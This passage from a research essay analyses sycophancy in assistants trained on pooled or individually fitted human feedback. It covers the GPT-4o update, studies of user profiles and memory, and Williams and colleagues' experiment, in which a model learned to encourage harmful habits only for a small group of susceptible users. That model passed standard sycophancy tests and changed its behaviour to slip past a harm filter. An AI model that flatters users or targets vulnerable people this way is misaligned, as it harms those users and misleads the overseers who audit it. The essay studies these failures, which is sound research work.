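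The smaller spread would still matter if reward models could learn it. With a starting rate of 10% and β at 5, the assistant would agree on 58% of false-stance prompts for a rater with a tilt of +0.5, compared with 1% for a rater with a tilt of −0.5. The null result is therefore good evidence that this method can rarely personalise agreement from ordinary rating data, but much weaker evidence that people want the same amount of agreement.

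Accuracy also ignores the strength of a preference. When Raj fitted personal baselines and slopes on PRISM, accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, but a measure of how much probability the model gives to people's actual choices improved by 5.7%, mostly because of a minority of participants with unusual baselines. Eldagla and colleagues judged the personal terms by accuracy, so repeating their comparison with this measure would be an easy first check.

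The frozen features also limit the method, because the personal term can only reweight information that the original reward model already represents linearly. If that information doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, as in most of the reward models Fein and colleagues audited, the personal term could capture a general liking for agreement but not a liking for agreement only when the user is right. Training the whole reward model on one person's data might capture preferences that this method cannot represent, but it would need more data to avoid memorising noise.

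### Scoring the same split on false-stance prompts

A better test would keep the fitted model but measure its reward tilt. Researchers could write several hundred false-stance prompts, each with agreeing and correcting answers matched for length and tone. Let a be the average of e(x, y) over agreeing answers minus the average over correcting ones. Because the reward is linear, user u's average tilt splits exactly into two parts:

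tilt of user u = aᵀV w̄ + aᵀV δ_u

The bias toward agreement in a rater's reward model has two parts: the bias that every rater's model inherits from the pool, and what fitting to that individual adds or removes. Researchers could separate the two without collecting new ratings by using data from the 941 Community Alignment annotators who have at least 100 English-language pairs.

Some of the spread in the personal part would be noise. Researchers could estimate how much by fitting δ_u separately to two halves of each person's conversations and checking whether the same people have high tilts in both. If the two sets of estimates don't correlate, the personal tilts are estimation error.

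The personal tilts should also predict real choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader could identify the held-out pairs in which only one answer contains unwarranted agreement. The main experiment has 9,010 held-out pairs, of which only about 260 would qualify. With so few pairs, the standard error on the gain from personal terms could be as large as 4 points, equal to the gain expected from a spread of 0.5. The larger group of 941 annotators has 66,540 held-out pairs, of which about 1,900 would qualify, and this would reduce the standard error to at most 1.6 points.

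Researchers could also estimate the spread directly by adapting Movva and colleagues' approach. They would fit a separate weight for each annotator on whether an answer contains unwarranted agreement, and estimate the variance of those weights, τ², across all 3,603 annotators. The grader would have to read the prompt as well as the answers, because the same sentence can be agreement with one user and a correction of another.

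This is feasible even though each person's weight would be estimated imprecisely. With six relevant pairs per person and a τ² of 0.25, the individual estimates would have a variance of about 0.25 + 4/6 = 0.92. The standard error of the estimated τ² would be roughly 0.92 × √(2/3603), or 0.02, far smaller than the assumed τ² of 0.25. The true standard error would be somewhat larger, because each choice among four answers produces three related pairs.

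Mistakes by the grader are a bigger concern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three AI graders on the other two datasets, and any two gave the same verdict on whether an answer contained unwarranted agreement only 71% to 78% of the time. Random mistakes would make annotators look more alike than they are, so clear differences among them would be more convincing than another null result.

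## Models trained on everyone's feedback that still adapt agreement to each user

In the worked example, the pooled assistant agreed with 21% of false claims, whoever was using it. Real assistants respond to the whole conversation, which can reveal a lot about the user. An assistant trained on everyone's feedback can therefore agree more with some users than with others, even if nobody has fitted a reward model to any of them.

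### When the conversation reveals the rater

Suppose a company trains an assistant directly on the reactions of three users, whose agreement weights are 0, 1 and 2. Under the idealised training described earlier, the assistant responds to each kind of message with the average weight of the users who write such messages. If messages reveal nothing about the writer, that average is 1 for everyone. If writing style identifies each user exactly, the assistant learns each user's own weight, just as it would from three one-rater reward models.

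The table uses the same starting rate of 10% and β of 1.

| What the context reveals | Agreement for users with weights 0, 1, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23%, 23%, 23% | 23% |
| Half of each user's deviation from the average | 15%, 23%, 33% | 24% |
| Everything | 10%, 23%, 45% | 26% |

(The first row shows 23% instead of 21% because this assistant learns directly from the rewards, without a Bradley-Terry model.) The average hardly changes, but the gap between the first and third users grows from 0 to 35 points. Pooling therefore weakens the effect of one person's preference for agreement only if the trained model can't distinguish that person from the others.

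A model can learn to adapt its agreement to each rater only if the context contains information about that rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the hired annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. When people rate replies to their own messages, those messages give the model information about them. Author-coupled labelling may therefore let the model learn the personal deviations dᵢ that pooling would otherwise cancel, in addition to raising the average weight μ.

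### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update drew on ratings from a very large number of users. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI published a longer post-mortem on 2 May, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes. OpenAI says the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it says the update's changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

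A small change in the mix of signals can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal has a reward tilt of −0.5 on false-stance prompts and the thumbs signal has a tilt of +0.8. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the reward, the combined tilt is −0.24. With equal shares it is +0.15. With β at 5 and a starting rate of 10%, the first mixture produces an assistant that agrees 3% of the time, and the second produces one that agrees 19% of the time. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no measurements of this kind.)

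According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before launch. The company had told its testers to focus on tone and style, and some thought the model seemed slightly off. It launched the update anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people. Those users were reacting to replies to their own messages, just like the people who had supplied the thumbs ratings. A general liking for agreement would have made a more agreeable model look better in both the tests and the ratings.

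Everyone received the same updated model, but what pleased people varied between conversations. OpenAI lists validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. A single learned habit of endorsing whatever the user feels would produce all of these. Although pooling feedback can cancel users' opposing opinions, it can't remove this habit of agreeing with whoever is writing.

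The episode is weaker evidence about differences between users because OpenAI's account doesn't show whether agreement rose most for the people who had rewarded it or by about the same amount for everyone.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful validation

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to treat a small group of users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that is small and old by today's standards. Another language model simulated each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, and repeated the whole cycle several times. They used no separate reward model, either pooled or personal.

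In the most relevant setting, simulated users described a harmful habit or impulse to a therapy chatbot. Most gave sensible feedback, but some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit or impulse. A short background note described these susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users fell.

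Feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't protect the susceptible 2% if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that the susceptible users have an agreement weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of −1. A model that can't tell them apart learns the average weight, −0.94, and with β at 1 its agreement falls from 10% to 4.2% for everybody. A model that can always tell them apart agrees with the susceptible users 45% of the time and with the others 4% of the time. Its average agreement across all users is 4.8%, so an audit that reports only the average would barely show the difference.

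The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had published. To see a difference, a developer would have had to test it on conversations resembling those of the susceptible users.

In a follow-up experiment, the model learned the harmful behaviour without being told which users were gullible. The background notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned even faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful at first.

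The researchers also removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the later conversation could distinguish them. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. The mistakes harm people who never rewarded such replies. When feedback is pooled, a person's taste for agreement can affect strangers who resemble them, whereas in a one-rater reward model it would affect only that person's assistant.

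### What the simulation leaves open

Williams and colleagues tested no real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such a model would be costly and possibly unethical. They argue that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible. It is harder to know how clearly such people reveal themselves.

In the invented example, encouraging users who show a particular cue is worthwhile only if more than a third of them are susceptible. If 2% of all users are susceptible, the cue must be about 25 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. An explicit background note easily reaches it, but a real user's writing style may not. When the notes were removed and the remaining cues were made subtle, the model distinguished the groups poorly after one turn but well after two.

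The simulated ratings were also more informative than real ones. Every conversation received a score, and susceptible users consistently preferred the harmful replies. Real users rate few replies and do so for many reasons. The experiment therefore shows that training on pooled feedback can concentrate harmful agreement on a small group, but not how often this happens in practice.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in one setting, where a booking tool always failed, the model stopped claiming that the booking had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, which the filter often missed. A penalty for agreement could likewise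 shift a model towards harmful behaviour that the penalty misses.

Williams and colleagues expected the problem to get worse if each user had a separate set of adjustable parameters, but they didn't test this. Fitting a reward model to one rater might well give a more accurate picture of that person than cues in a conversation do. It would also reduce the risk of treating one user like another.

### Adding a profile to the prompt

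Many assistants also store information about their users and add it to the prompt, which can change how much they agree without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this effect on 14 models, using 3,298 messages, each tailored to one of 953 synthetic personas. Each message made a claim that the assistant should not simply endorse.

Placing that persona's one-paragraph profile before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in every model, from +0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile of a very different persona changed the average by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. So the increase came from the match between the profile and the message, not just from having a profile.

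The effect was weaker in longer prompts. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding, adding the matched profile raised agreement by 3.87 points. After the same amount of conversation with the persona, it raised agreement by 1.82 points, possibly because the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. Without a profile, social conversation raised agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different persona, while the technical conversation lowered it by 1.45 points.

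These results come from a stress test in which the researchers wrote messages to invite sycophancy, used synthetic personas, and turned off extended reasoning in all 14 models. Some models also started close to zero on the yes-or-no measure, which makes small changes hard to detect. On the seven-step agreeability scale, several of these models shifted toward agreement without reaching inappropriate agreement.

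### Memory built from real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real people's chats in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot for everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

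The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile generated from that history. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
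| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when given a user's history, at least on these ten conflicts. Llama 4 Scout reacted to conversations but not to profiles, so developers can't assume that a safeguard tested on one form of memory will work for the other.

Adding synthetic chats with no personal details raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Part of the increase from real conversations may therefore be unrelated to the user.

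The profiles had large effects even though the conflicts weren't the students' own, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile unrelated to the message had almost no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that Jain and colleagues accompanied each memory profile with an instruction to personalise the response. They suggest that such instructions may influence agreement more than the user's information does.

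A third study, Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), supports this explanation. It also used Reddit conflicts in which the user was at fault, and added randomly chosen personas without telling the models how to use them. Across nine models, the personas made the responses more validating and more hedged but didn't change how much responsibility the responses assigned to the user.

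In open-ended advice, the same study found that personas made models challenge users more. An AI judge compared answers with and without a persona, and chose the personalised one as more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time, but as more emotionally validating 66% of the time. An answer can therefore become warmer and less sycophantic at once, so a test that scores only tone would miss the drop in sycophancy.

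### Whether agreement follows the user's taste

A user profile can make a model agree more with everyone, or mainly with users who like agreement. Only the second effect would be the concentration of agreement that fitting a reward model to one rater might cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two AI judges score how strongly each persona's description suggested a wish for validation. In their statistical model, a matched profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.58. This multiplier was only about 7% larger for a persona whose score was one standard deviation higher. By comparison, it would be 65% larger if agreement weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 and an assistant followed them fully (β = 1). The analysis was exploratory and each persona had different messages, so it can't rule out a stronger link. But it suggests that profiles raised agreement for most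 personas, regardless of how much they wanted validation.

Kelley and Riedl found more evidence of tailoring in debates, where a user said that they agreed or disagreed with the model's argument. Adding a persona made the reply more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. The odds of this were about 1.8 times as high for personas that seemed to prefer validation. The tailoring may have been easier to see in debates because being open to someone's position is a milder response than endorsing a false claim.

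Over ten rounds of argument with one model, a persona alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often. The model abandoned its position more often when the opponent's arguments drew on the persona's supposed personal experience. Some adaptation may therefore come from what users say about themselves in an argument, and restricting stored profiles wouldn't prevent that.

A user's current message can have more effect than a profile. Without a profile, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average when the messages suggested that the user was unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it. That 20-point difference is almost three times the average effect of a matched profile. It may reflect pressure from the user as well as the user's preferences, since people who don't want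 to hear objections may also state their claims more forcefully.

Profiles have a clearer effect on which opinions a model supports. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of PRISK, a set of tests covering 13 models. One persona, a committed pragmatist who finds German idealism deliberately obscure, asks for an evaluation of the philosopher Hegel. An AI judge scored the answer from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it stayed as balanced as one written without knowledge of the user and 0 meant it leaned heavily toward the user's preference.

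The average score was 87 with no user information, 67 with retrieved memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. This fall of about 62 points can't be read as an equal rise in agreement with false claims, because someone who asks a philosophical question might reasonably welcome an answer that starts from their own school of thought. The score also seems to reflect something besides personalisation, since three models scored only 49 to 55 with no user information.

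When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the user's profile, 94.8% of responses switched sides, so the direction of the answer came from the user's stated opinion. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in political explanations that a model wrote for real students. Having a student's history didn't by itself make the explanations closer to that student's views, but they were closer when the model had correctly inferred those views.

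Wang and colleagues also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated each with 20 personas. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the personas triggered sycophancy. For only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. These figures probably overstate how widespread the effect is, because questions that trigger sycophancy with many personas were more likely to enter the sample. Still, they are consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that people's wish for validation made little difference. Profiles seem to determine whose opinion a model supports, but the model's tendency to agree seems much the same for most users.

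The evidence is less consistent on questions of fact. Kelley and Riedl found that personas didn't systematically increase sycophancy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. But Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, report that personalised models sometimes give answers that fit the user's history instead of the truth. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a matched profile raised inappropriate agreement with factual claims by about 5 percentage points, from 17%. Those claims were tailored to the persona, so the profile may have made them seem more central to the user's identity.

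### Why these effect sizes don't apply to reward models

Fitting a reward model to one rater changes the agreement weight w in the formula from the worked examples. A user profile changes only the trained model's input, which is closer to changing p, the rate at which the model agrees in that context.

The effects of a user profile and individual fitting could add up. If a profile multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.58, an assistant that agreed with 10% of false claims would agree with 15%. Training on a reward model fitted to the rater with a weight of 2 would raise the 10% to 45%, and adding the profile would raise it to 56%. This assumes that the effects are independent, which nobody has tested. If the profile already gives the model the rater's preferences, individual fitting might add less.

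One-rater fitting should become more accurate as comparisons accumulate, but a profile's effect doesn't necessarily grow with more context, and it weakened after a long conversation. Fitting can also make an assistant blunter, whereas the matched profiles raised average agreement in all 14 models, with little sign of a smaller effect for personas who welcomed disagreement.

The remedies differ too. A developer can delete a profile, leave it out when a question has a factual answer, or change the instruction that comes with it, but removing a preference that training has built into a model's weights would usually require more training. Wang and colleagues tried changing the instruction, asking models to consider whether the user's information was necessary before answering. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's balance score from 15 to 34, still far below its score of nearly 100 without user information.

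Even the profile studies can't be compared directly, because they measured different behaviours and AI judges applied different standards to each. Endorsement of unsupported claims rose 7 points, failure to mention any fault rose 45 points, and a balance score fell 62 points. None of these figures predicts how much more sycophantic a one-rater reward model would be.

Given these studies, a fair test of individual fitting should control for access to the user's history. If only the personal assistant can see that history, researchers could attribute to the reward model an effect that the history alone would have produced. They could instead train one assistant on pooled rewards and another on one person's rewards, then test both on the same false-stance prompts, with and without that person's profile. The difference between the two assistants when both have the profile would show what individual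 fitting adds to an assistant that already adapts to its users.
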